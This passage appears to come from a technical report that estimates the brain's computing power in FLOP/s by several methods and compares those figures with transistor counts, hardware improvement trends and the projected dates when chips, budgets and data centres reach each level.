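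Together, the replies make it unlikely that every neuron needs a deep network, but they do not rule it out, and 10¹⁷ is not a safe upper limit.

### Scaling up from a part of the brain

Moravec avoided the question of what a neuron does. He took a piece of the nervous system whose job engineers had already learned to program, the retina at the back of the eye, and Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, sets out the calculation:

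1. The optic nerve carries signals from a million cells, each of which reports edges or motion in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a motion.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

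This allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand neurons achieve together.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, checks his estimate for the brain against chess. The computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue, used special-purpose chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would make the two equal. But nobody has measured that fraction. If it were one in 3,000, the same reasoning would imply a brain a hundred times more powerful than Moravec estimated.

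The first three steps probably underestimate how much computation the retina does. It also anticipates the path of moving objects, adapts to different levels of light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. The last step depends on how size is measured. Moravec compared volumes and weights, but published weights for the retina differ twentyfold. The brain is 1,000 to 10,000 times larger by number of neurons, and 100,000 to a million times larger by number of synapses. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Moravec defended using volume and weight on the grounds that neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed, while Sandberg preferred to count neurons.

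More recent models of the retina require far more computation. Carlsmith examined two neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells in response to natural images, one for salamanders and the other for primates. He estimated that they use 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s, respectively, for each cell that sends signals down the optic nerve, where Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. These results are fragile. The simulated cells in the salamander model share most of the arithmetic, so the computation per cell falls from about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s when the network predicts a handful of cells to 10⁷ when it predicts 2,500. The networks also attempt a harder task than Moravec's programs, because they predict a cell's actual spikes.

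Carlsmith applies the same method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. An efficient image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. He supposes that matching full human performance would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. More and less demanding guesses widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls his guesses for the 100-fold and 1% figures "very made-up", and takes the result only as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is not far too low.

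Kurzweil based his main estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second on models of parts of the brain. A model of how the brain locates sounds suggested 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, used about 10⁴ per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Kurzweil chose a figure ten times the larger of the two. The models he used covered specialised regions, and neither he nor Moravec could show that the rest of the brain needs as much computation per neuron or per gram.

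### Simulating the brain at different levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom asked for more than equal performance. They wanted to know what it would take to emulate a particular brain, and they made a separate estimate for each level of biological detail. Grace (2015) and Carlsmith between them report these figures:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| The combined activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
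| Each neuron's spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10²² |
| The chemistry inside each part as well | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Participants in a workshop on brain emulation favoured simulating the brain at levels of detail that would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS, though Carlsmith notes that people who attend such a workshop are a heavily selected group.

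The estimate for spiking neurons is already ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, and much of the gap comes from the method of counting. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts by the time-steps per second, which counts operations for every synapse at every step. Carlsmith points out that their inputs, 10¹⁵ parts with 10 operations each at 1,000 steps a second, come to 10¹⁹, so the figure of 10¹⁸ looks inconsistent with the rest of the table. He regards all these estimates as very rough.

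The lower rows show how much computation it would take to copy biology without knowing which details matter. They are poor guides to the hardware needed for human-level performance, because nobody has shown that a brain's abilities depend on the position of each molecule.

### The limit set by energy

Physics offers a ceiling that does not require any knowledge of neurons. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases some heat. The minimum follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy cannot fall. The entropy of a system that could be in any of W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit of unknown value has two possible states. Erasing it means resetting it to zero whatever it was before, which leaves one state, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. The surroundings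 must gain at least as much. Releasing heat Q at temperature T adds entropy Q/T, and therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits per second.

The upper limit in FLOP/s depends on how many bits each operation erases. Carlsmith's highest figure is 7 × 10²¹, for one erased bit per operation. The limit falls to about 10²¹ for 8-bit operations and to about 10¹⁹ for the multiplier circuits in today's chips. Sandberg (2016) gave a higher limit, 1.6 × 10²² operations per second, because he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The formula gives that value when the logarithm of 2 is taken to base 10 instead of base e, so the difference is probably a mistake.

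These figures limit what a conventional computer could do on the brain's power supply. They also limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, but only if the brain erases at least as many bits as a conventional computer would in doing the same work. That could be false for two reasons. In theory, a machine can carry out long computations while erasing very few bits if it keeps enough information to reverse each step. A physical process can also use little energy but take a lot of computation to simulate. Simulating the brain at four of Sandberg and Bostrom's six levels of detail would take more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, although the brain carries out all the processes those levels describe on 20 watts.

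Various experts told Carlsmith they were quite confident that the maximum number of bits the brain could erase each second is far larger than the number of FLOP/s needed to match it. The best reason is that neurons use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that cells and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy for the information they handle. If that held for the brain's whole energy supply, the brain would process only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second, close to the range estimated by counting signals. Ma and Guo's speculative figure of 79% of the maximum possible efficiency contradicts this.

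Running a deep network that imitates a single neuron for every neuron in the brain would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about twice what a computer at Landauer's limit could do with 8-bit operations on 20 watts. Either the networks do a lot of arithmetic that has no equivalent in the cells, or the cells use physics that takes a lot of computation to simulate. The first explanation seems more likely, since nobody had shown that the network was as small as it could be.

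### Estimating from communication

AI Impacts estimates that the brain performs 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS), the measure of communication from the first section. It found that eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' estimate provides less independent support than it seems to, because its TEPS figure for the brain is a count of spikes arriving at synapses and falls inside Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second. AI Impacts in effect allows 500 to 600 operations per spike, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. It takes its ratio from the design of supercomputers instead of from biology, and a machine built for a different purpose would give a different ratio. In a loose comparison, Christiano judged that the brain moves information no better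 than a V100 GPU does, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate.

### How much is probably enough

In Carlsmith's judgment, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required is below 10%. He gives the most weight to estimates based on counting the brain's signals, and he finds the arguments that their range is too high more persuasive than the arguments that it is too low.

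He warns that his training is in philosophy, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample. He suspects that the way he found them favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. The figures also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, which real machines often cannot do.

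His conclusion is also about how much computation would be enough, which is easier to argue for than how much is necessary. A program might match human performance with less computation than any of these methods suggests, because evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells in a small volume and could not start again with a new design. Emulating a particular person could take far more. For forecasts about capability, 10¹⁵ is a reasonable central figure, with 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as the range to test and a small chance that the true figure is much higher.

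| Method | Who | Estimate (FLOP/s unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting signals between neurons | Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Counting signals, 1,000 calculations each | Kurzweil | 10¹⁹ calculations per second |
| Updating every synapse each millisecond | Carlsmith | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ or more |
| A deep network for every neuron | Carlsmith, from Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Retina, scaled up by size | Moravec | 10¹⁴ instructions per second (about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) |
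| Moravec's retina figure, other scaling factors | Carlsmith | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second |
| Networks that predict retinal spikes, scaled up | Carlsmith | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Image recognition, scaled up from the visual cortex | Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Models of small brain regions, scaled up | Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ calculations per second |
| Emulation, groups of neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁵ |
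| Emulation, range favoured at their workshop | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ |
| Emulation, proteins to single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²⁷ to 10⁴³ |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | Christiano | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Theoretical model of energy efficiency | Ma and Guo | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ |
| Ceiling from Landauer's limit at 20 watts | Carlsmith | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹, depending on bits erased per operation |
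| Overall judgement | Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ more likely than not enough; under 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required |

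## How many transistors would match the brain's connections?

A cruder comparison counts parts and ignores what the brain computes. In February 2017 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese company SoftBank, told a trade show in Barcelona that the transistors on a chip would outnumber the neurons in a human brain by 2018. SoftBank had recently bought the chip designer ARM for $32 billion, and Fortune (2017) quotes Son giving this as a reason for the purchase.

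Sabin's *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity* reports Son's argument that neurons and transistors are comparable because both are either on or off. Son assumed 30 billion neurons instead of the usual 86 billion, but said the exact number was unimportant because brains stay the same while chips would have a million times more transistors in 30 years. He expected a single chip to have an IQ of 10,000 by 2047. Total Telecom (2017) gives the increase in transistors as 30 times, probably by mistake, since Sabin quotes Son directly.

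Son was a little early for ordinary chips. A 2024 NVIDIA conference presentation gives 21 billion transistors for the company's Volta GPU, released in 2017, and 54 billion for Ampere, released in 2020. But the American company Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, had already reached 1.2 trillion in August 2019, according to AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*.

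Having more transistors than the brain has neurons is a weak milestone, because the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. A chip with 86 billion transistors would need about 1,200 times as many to match 10¹⁴ synapses, and 12,000 times as many to match 10¹⁵. If the count doubles every two years, that takes another 20 to 27 years. Sabin's article also shows a slide in which Son forecast that chips would have more transistors than the brain has connections by 2045. At the same doubling rate, starting from 30 billion transistors in 2018, chips would reach 10¹⁴ in about 2041 and 10¹⁵ in about 2048, so his date fits the usual range of synapse counts.

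### Transistor counts and the dates they give

The answer depends on what counts as one chip. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the machines that print circuits cannot make one much larger than 800 square millimetres. To get past this limit, manufacturers join several dies in one package, which software can treat as a single chip. NVIDIA (2024) did this with its Blackwell GPU, which has 208 billion transistors on two dies of the maximum size. NVIDIA says Blackwell's successor, Rubin, has 336 billion, also on two dies. AMD lists 320 billion for its rival MI455X.

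Cerebras avoids the limit by using almost an entire wafer as one processor. Its third version, the WSE-3, came out in 2024 (ServeTheHome, 2026). The current model, the WSE-3 Turbo, has 4 trillion transistors, according to Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Volta | 2017 | 21 billion | one die |
| Nvidia Ampere | 2020 | 54 billion | one die |
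| Nvidia Hopper | 2022 | 80 billion | one die |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 208 billion | two dies |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | two dies |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 320 billion | several dies |
| Cerebras WSE-1 | 2019 | 1.2 trillion | one wafer |
| Cerebras WSE-2 | 2021 | 2.6 trillion | one wafer |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 2024 | 4 trillion | one wafer |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 2026 | 4 trillion | one wafer |

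These counts leave out the memory chips that sit beside the processor in a GPU package. Rubin's memory adds another 2.5 trillion transistors, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. That is about one transistor per bit, since the memory holds 288 gigabytes, or 2.3 trillion bits.

The dates in the next table show when each count would reach 10¹⁴, the low end of the range for synapses, if it kept doubling at a constant rate. They are extrapolations, not forecasts by the manufacturers.

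| Starting point | Transistors | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, one die, 2024 | 104 billion | 2044 | 2049 |
| Blackwell, package, 2024 | 208 billion | 2042 | 2046 |
| WSE-3, 2024 | 4 trillion | 2033 | 2036 |
| Rubin, one die, 2026 | 168 billion | 2044 | 2049 |
| Rubin, package, 2026 | 336 billion | 2042 | 2047 |
| Rubin, package with memory, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 2036 | 2039 |
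| WSE-3 Turbo, 2026 | 4 trillion | 2035 | 2038 |

A target of 10¹⁵ would add 6.6 years at the two-year rate and 8.3 years at the slower one.

The newest chips have fallen behind the two-year rate. Doubling Blackwell's count would have given 416 billion transistors by 2026, but Rubin has 336 billion. AMD's count rose by 72% from the previous generation, largely because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, has a denser new manufacturing process, according to ServeTheHome. Cerebras has added no transistors in two years. Its new CS-4 computer doubles performance by running the same generation of wafer at higher power and clock frequency, according to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026). Because its processor already fills the wafer, Cerebras can add transistors only by shrinking them, so the 2033 date has slipped to 2035.

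Nvidia's longer record gives a better idea of the pace. From Volta to Rubin, the transistor count per package rose sixteenfold in nine years, doubling every 27 months. But one of those four doublings came from adding a second die. The count per die rose eightfold, doubling every three years. If each trend continued, a package would reach 10¹⁴ transistors in about 2044 and a single die in about 2054.

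### The trillion-transistor package

The chip industry's projections are far below the brain's number of connections. In 2022, when the largest commercial processors had about 100 billion transistors, Intel predicted a trillion by 2030, according to PC Gamer's *Intel says there will be one trillion transistors on chips by 2030*. Intel planned to reach that number by combining smaller dies, stacking them and using materials only three atoms thick.

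Two years later, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, and its chief scientist, Philip Wong, were more cautious. In *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, they forecast that a GPU made of several dies would pass a trillion transistors "within a decade". They noted that one of TSMC's packaging methods already had room for six full-size processor dies. Six dies as dense as Rubin's would hold a trillion transistors, so the forecast does not require transistors to shrink much further. Rubin's count has to triple to reach a trillion, which would take until about 2029 if counts double every two years and 2031 if they double every three. Intel's date therefore looks plausible, and TSMC's forecast seems very likely to come true.

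However, joining more dies is not routine. According to Lockwood, Nvidia announced in March 2025 a four-die package called Rubin Ultra for 2027. At Rubin's density, it would have about 670 billion transistors. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* mentions unconfirmed reports that Nvidia has cancelled the four-die version.

A trillion transistors is a hundredth of 10¹⁴. If Intel's prediction came true in 2030 and the count then doubled every two years, it would reach 10¹⁴ in about 2043. TSMC's forecast implies a tenfold rise in ten years, and at that rate the date would be 2054. Packaging alone would not be enough, because 10¹⁴ transistors would fill about 600 dies of Rubin's size and density. The transistors would have to become much smaller or be stacked in many more layers. According to Communications of the ACM, Victor Moroz, a scientist at the design-software company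 Synopsys, predicted in 2016 that Moore's law would last at least until 2043, when a transistor would be down to a single atom. That is about the same year that doubling every two years would bring the count to 10¹⁴.

### How many transistors does a synapse take?

All these dates depend on the assumption that one transistor can stand in for one synapse. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of the brain, give some idea of how many transistors a synapse needs in practice. The best-known example is TrueNorth, which IBM and Cornell University presented in 2014. It has 5.4 billion transistors, a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, according to Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*. That is about 21 transistors per synapse, including the circuits for the neurons and for the communication between them.

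At the same ratio, 10¹⁴ synapses would take 2.1 × 10¹⁵ transistors. The extra factor of 21 is 4.4 doublings, or nearly nine years at the two-year rate. It moves the date from 2042 to 2051 for the Rubin package, and from 2035 to 2044 for the Cerebras wafer. TrueNorth's count includes the memory that holds its synapses, so it may be fairer to include Rubin's memory too, which would give 2045. Several of these calculations give dates near 2045, but equally defensible choices give dates a decade earlier or later, so the agreement with Kurzweil's forecast is not evidence for it.

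The ratio of 21 transistors per synapse could be too low because TrueNorth's synapses do not learn, and synapses that adjusted their own strengths would need more circuitry. IBM trained the network on a conventional supercomputer that simulated the chip, then loaded the resulting settings into TrueNorth. The ratio could also be too high, since a chip that used the same circuits for many synapses in turn would need far fewer transistors per synapse.

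TrueNorth's designers accepted a higher transistor count to save energy. Its circuits work only when a signal arrives, and the chip uses about 70 milliwatts, whereas an Intel processor of similar size would use more than 100 watts. In a test of finding people, cyclists and other objects in a video, it used 176,000 times less energy than a general-purpose processor simulating the same kind of network, and it handled each frame 100 times faster. That comparison overstates TrueNorth's advantage, because general-purpose processors are poorly suited to simulating such networks.

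IBM's ultimate goal was a computer the size of a shoebox with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, running on one kilowatt. That many synapses would take about 390,000 TrueNorth chips, which would use 27 kilowatts. The largest system IBM was planning in 2016 had 4,096 chips, enough for about 1% of the synapses.

Neuromorphic chips have since found narrower uses. In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, Riaz describes commercial processors for cameras and sensors that must run on very little power, and expects such chips to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them. The largest transistor counts are therefore found in machines designed very differently from the brain.

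### What a synapse does and what a switch does

A synapse stores a weight and applies it in the same place. Riaz explains that this saves the brain the time and energy an ordinary chip spends moving data between its memory and processor. Synapses in rat brains store an estimated 4.7 bits each, so a chip would need about five transistors to store one synapse's weight, at one per bit, and more to apply and adjust it.

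The transistor's advantage is speed. The Intel processors that Communications of the ACM compares with TrueNorth run at 3 to 5 billion cycles a second, while TrueNorth's neurons fire about ten times a second on average. Carlsmith estimates that a synapse in the brain receives a spike only once a second or less. A circuit that did one multiplication per cycle at a billion cycles a second could therefore do the arithmetic for a billion synapses in turn, if memory could deliver their weights quickly enough. A synapse, by contrast, serves only one connection and sits idle when no spike arrives.

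Chips compare much less favorably with the brain by transistor count than by arithmetic speed. One Rubin package has about a three-hundredth of 10¹⁴ transistors, but it performs up to 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. That is 50 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the whole brain.

Many connections can share the same arithmetic circuits, but each connection's weight needs its own storage. The part-for-part comparison therefore makes most sense for memory.

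### Why a data centre already exceeds the count

The dates in the 2030s and later apply to a single chip or package. A group of chips can have as many transistors as its owner will buy. Together, 1,250 Hopper GPUs have 10¹⁴ transistors, and Liu and Wong say that training ChatGPT takes tens of thousands of Ampere and Hopper GPUs. Even if all were the older Ampere model, 20,000 GPUs would have more than 10¹⁵ transistors, the upper end of the range for synapses.

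Nvidia now sells a single rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that exceeds the lower figure. It has 220 trillion transistors by the company's count, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). That total must include memory, because the rack's 72 GPUs have only 24 trillion transistors without it and 204 trillion with it. Reaching 10¹⁴ without counting memory would take the GPUs of five racks.

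NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin POD, a larger installation of 40 racks, has 1.2 quadrillion transistors (1.2 × 10¹⁵). This count seems to exclude memory, because the POD's 1,152 GPUs would fill 16 NVL72 racks, and those racks alone would have 3.5 quadrillion transistors at 220 trillion each. Even by the lower count, the POD has more transistors than the brain has synapses. At TrueNorth's 21 transistors per synapse, two PODs would be enough for 10¹⁴ synapses and 18 for 10¹⁵.

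These totals don't measure how quickly the parts can communicate. A Rubin GPU can read its own memory at 22 terabytes a second, but it exchanges data with other GPUs in the rack at no more than 3.6 terabytes a second. Adding racks raises the transistor count without making those links faster.

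## When do the trend lines reach the brain, and which already have?

Some hardware has already matched the brain in arithmetic speed. Single accelerators passed Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in 2023. The largest AI data centre reached roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2026, a level he considers more than 90% likely to be enough to match it. Cheap or energy-efficient hardware is much further behind. At current rates, a machine that runs on 20 watts, as the brain does, will not reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s until the late 2030s.

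### How quickly the hardware is improving

The best public data on single chips come from Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 accelerators. According to Epoch AI, the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Nvidia's recent chips have improved at about the same rate, from 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the H100 in 2022 to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the Blackwell Ultra in 2025, or one doubling every 2.2 years.

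Tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, also made chips much faster. Nvidia's 2017 V100 is about four times faster with its tensor cores than without them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, speed per chip has grown by a factor of 1.6 a year since 2015, doubling about every 1.5 years. That figure probably includes the gains from tensor cores.

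Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, computing power per dollar grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend that depends so heavily on one generation of chips is a poor basis for a twenty-year forecast. Since the early 2010s, the doubling time has been about 2.5 years, and the dates below use both doubling times.

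Estimates of how fast energy efficiency improves differ slightly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for the best chips. The later overview of AI chips repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), a doubling every 2.5 years, which is closer to the slower estimate.

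The speed of the largest machines has grown much faster than that of any single chip. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied about 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and found that the speed of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips in a machine and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Each year, hardware cost also rose 1.9-fold and power use doubled, so the trend reflects higher spending as much as better technology.

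Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the trend has since sped up. The leading machine in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), with 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Extending the trend from there gives about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in June 2027. Colossus's successor, Colossus 2, reached that level by November 2026, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI calculates that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

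| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one accelerator, 16-bit | 1.36× | 2.3 years |
| Speed of one accelerator, since 2015 | 1.6× | 1.5 years |
| Computing power per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Computing power per dollar, since the early 2010s | 1.32× | 2.5 years |
| Computing power per watt, best chips | 1.4× | 2 years |
| Computing power per watt, leading AI supercomputers | 1.34× | 2.4 years |
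| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |

### The effect of the number format

All these trends depend on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. A trend therefore reaches the brain one doubling time earlier at 8 bits than at 16, and two doubling times earlier at 4 bits.

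Some of the past growth came from switching to number formats with fewer bits. AI developers trained their models mostly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, then with 16-bit numbers, and are now moving to 8-bit ones. Pilz and colleagues found that energy efficiency improved by 34% a year when they measured every machine at 16 bits, and by 51% a year when they used the fastest format each machine offered. Engineers cannot repeat this gain many more times, because the common formats already use only 8 or 4 bits. The slower trends at a fixed number of bits are therefore the better guide to the future.

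The brain's precision seems to fall between the 4-bit and 8-bit formats. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, fewer than the 26 synaptic strengths that Bartol and colleagues could distinguish, while an 8-bit number can take 256. Carlsmith also guessed that 8 bits would be enough. The dates below use 16 bits because that format has the best data, so they are slightly late. The difference is large at 4 bits, where Nvidia's Rubin can do up to 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, half of 10¹⁷.

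### AI Impacts' calculation of 2017

Most forecasts in this field give one date. AI Impacts instead gave a range for every input and worked out how uncertain the result was. Its question was when hardware would do as much computing as a brain for the same money. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The brain performs 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, an estimate based on how much its cells communicate.
2. A machine that costs no more than a person, at the group's $100 an hour over three years, has a purchase price of at most $2.6 million.
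3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the required price-performance, H, which is 4 × 10⁹ to 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar.
4. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered C, 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.
5. Price-performance multiplies by R each year. R is 1.16 if it improves tenfold every 16 years, and 1.78 if it improves tenfold every four years.
6. The waiting time in years is T = log(H/C) / log(R).

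The earliest date, 2003, combines the lowest brain requirement with the best hardware. This makes H/C 0.13, and with R at 1.16 the formula gives −14 years. The latest date, 2058, combines the highest brain requirement with the worst hardware. This makes H/C 433, and the same R gives +41 years. The slow growth rate produces both ends of the range because slower-growing hardware takes longer to reach a level above its current one and passed any level below it longer ago.

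Surprisingly, the group was less certain about the price of computers than about the brain. Its price estimates span a factor of 100, and its brain estimates only a factor of 34. But the brain estimates all come from one method, and estimates from other methods differ by far more.

The inputs are unlikely to all lie at their extremes, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each. The range narrowed to between 14 years in the past and 22 years in the future. With a much wider set of brain estimates, it grew to between 31 years in the past and 99 in the future. The group gave the narrow set a weight of 60% and the wide set 40%. It put the chance that the hardware already existed at 30%, that it would arrive by 2040 at 45%, and that it would come later at 25%, but said it was not confident in these figures.

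### The same calculation with present prices

At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits. This slightly overstates 16-bit performance, because part of the newest Nvidia chips' rating seems to come from an especially fast 4-bit mode.

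A chip also needs a server and a network. Pilz and colleagues multiply chip prices by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the connections between servers, then take off 15% for bulk discounts. These adjustments raise the cost by a factor of 1.7, which leaves about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar for a complete machine. The geometric midpoint of AI Impacts' range for 2017 is 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar. From that midpoint, growth has been about 43% a year, which is within the group's range of 16% to 78%.

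At this price, $2.6 million buys 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is above most of AI Impacts' range for the brain and about 130 times Carlsmith's central estimate.

The error bars are narrower now. Among the main unrestricted chips, the H100 is probably the worst value, at $26,000, and Google's TPU v6e is the best, though Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers rather than what an outside buyer would pay. With the extra costs included, the two chips provide 2.2 × 10¹⁰ and 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar, respectively. If price-performance grows by 36% a year, the low end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the formula gives −11 to +6 years, which puts the crossing date between about 2014 and 2031. On AI Impacts' assumptions, the chance that this date has already passed is probably well above half, up from 30% in 2017.

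Higher estimates of the brain's computing power give later dates. In 2015 Grace calculated the cost of an hour of brain-equivalent hardware under five estimates, and her figures imply when each hourly cost would fall to $100. The next table repeats her calculation with prices from the end of 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years and no allowance for electricity.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Cost per hour, 2015 | Cost per hour, end of 2025 | Reaches $100, Grace | Reaches $100, recalculated |
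|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | $0.02 | about 2009 | passed |
| Kurzweil, 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $7.50 | 2019 | passed |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons, 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $750 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical state, 10²² | $1 billion | $7.5 million | 2043 | 2053 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry, 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | $7.5 billion | 2055 | 2070 |

Grace assumed that prices would fall tenfold every four years. A tenfold fall has taken about five years, and at the recent rate the next one would take between five and six. The slower decline makes little difference to the nearer dates but delays the last one by 15 years.

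### Crossing dates for different machines

The next table compares four brain estimates from Carlsmith with five kinds of machine. The two budgets are $1,000, which Moravec and Kurzweil chose, and $2.6 million, from AI Impacts. Where a cell gives two dates, the first assumes the faster doubling time and the second the slower one.

| Machine (16-bit numbers) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
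| One accelerator | passed in 2016 | passed in 2023 | 2033–2037 | 2053–2068 |
| $1,000 of hardware | passed by 2023 | 2033–2036 | 2044–2053 | 2067–2086 |
| $2.6 million of hardware | passed by 2016 | passed by 2016 | passed in about 2025 | 2047–2058 |
| 20 watts | passed by 2024 | 2036–2040 | 2050–2058 | 2076–2094, if physics allowed |
| Largest AI data centre | passed before 2019 | passed before 2019 | passed before 2019 | passed in 2026, narrowly |

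The arithmetic uses the formula for crossing dates from the first section. One example from each kind of machine shows how it works:

- **One accelerator, 10¹⁷.** Blackwell Ultra performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the gap is a factor of 40, or 5.3 doublings. At 2.3 years each they take about 12 years from August 2025, which gives 2037.
- **$1,000, 10¹⁷.** At 5.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, $1,000 buys 5.1 × 10¹³. The gap is a factor of about 2,000, or 10.9 doublings. At 1.7 years each they take 18.6 years from the end of 2025, which gives 2044.
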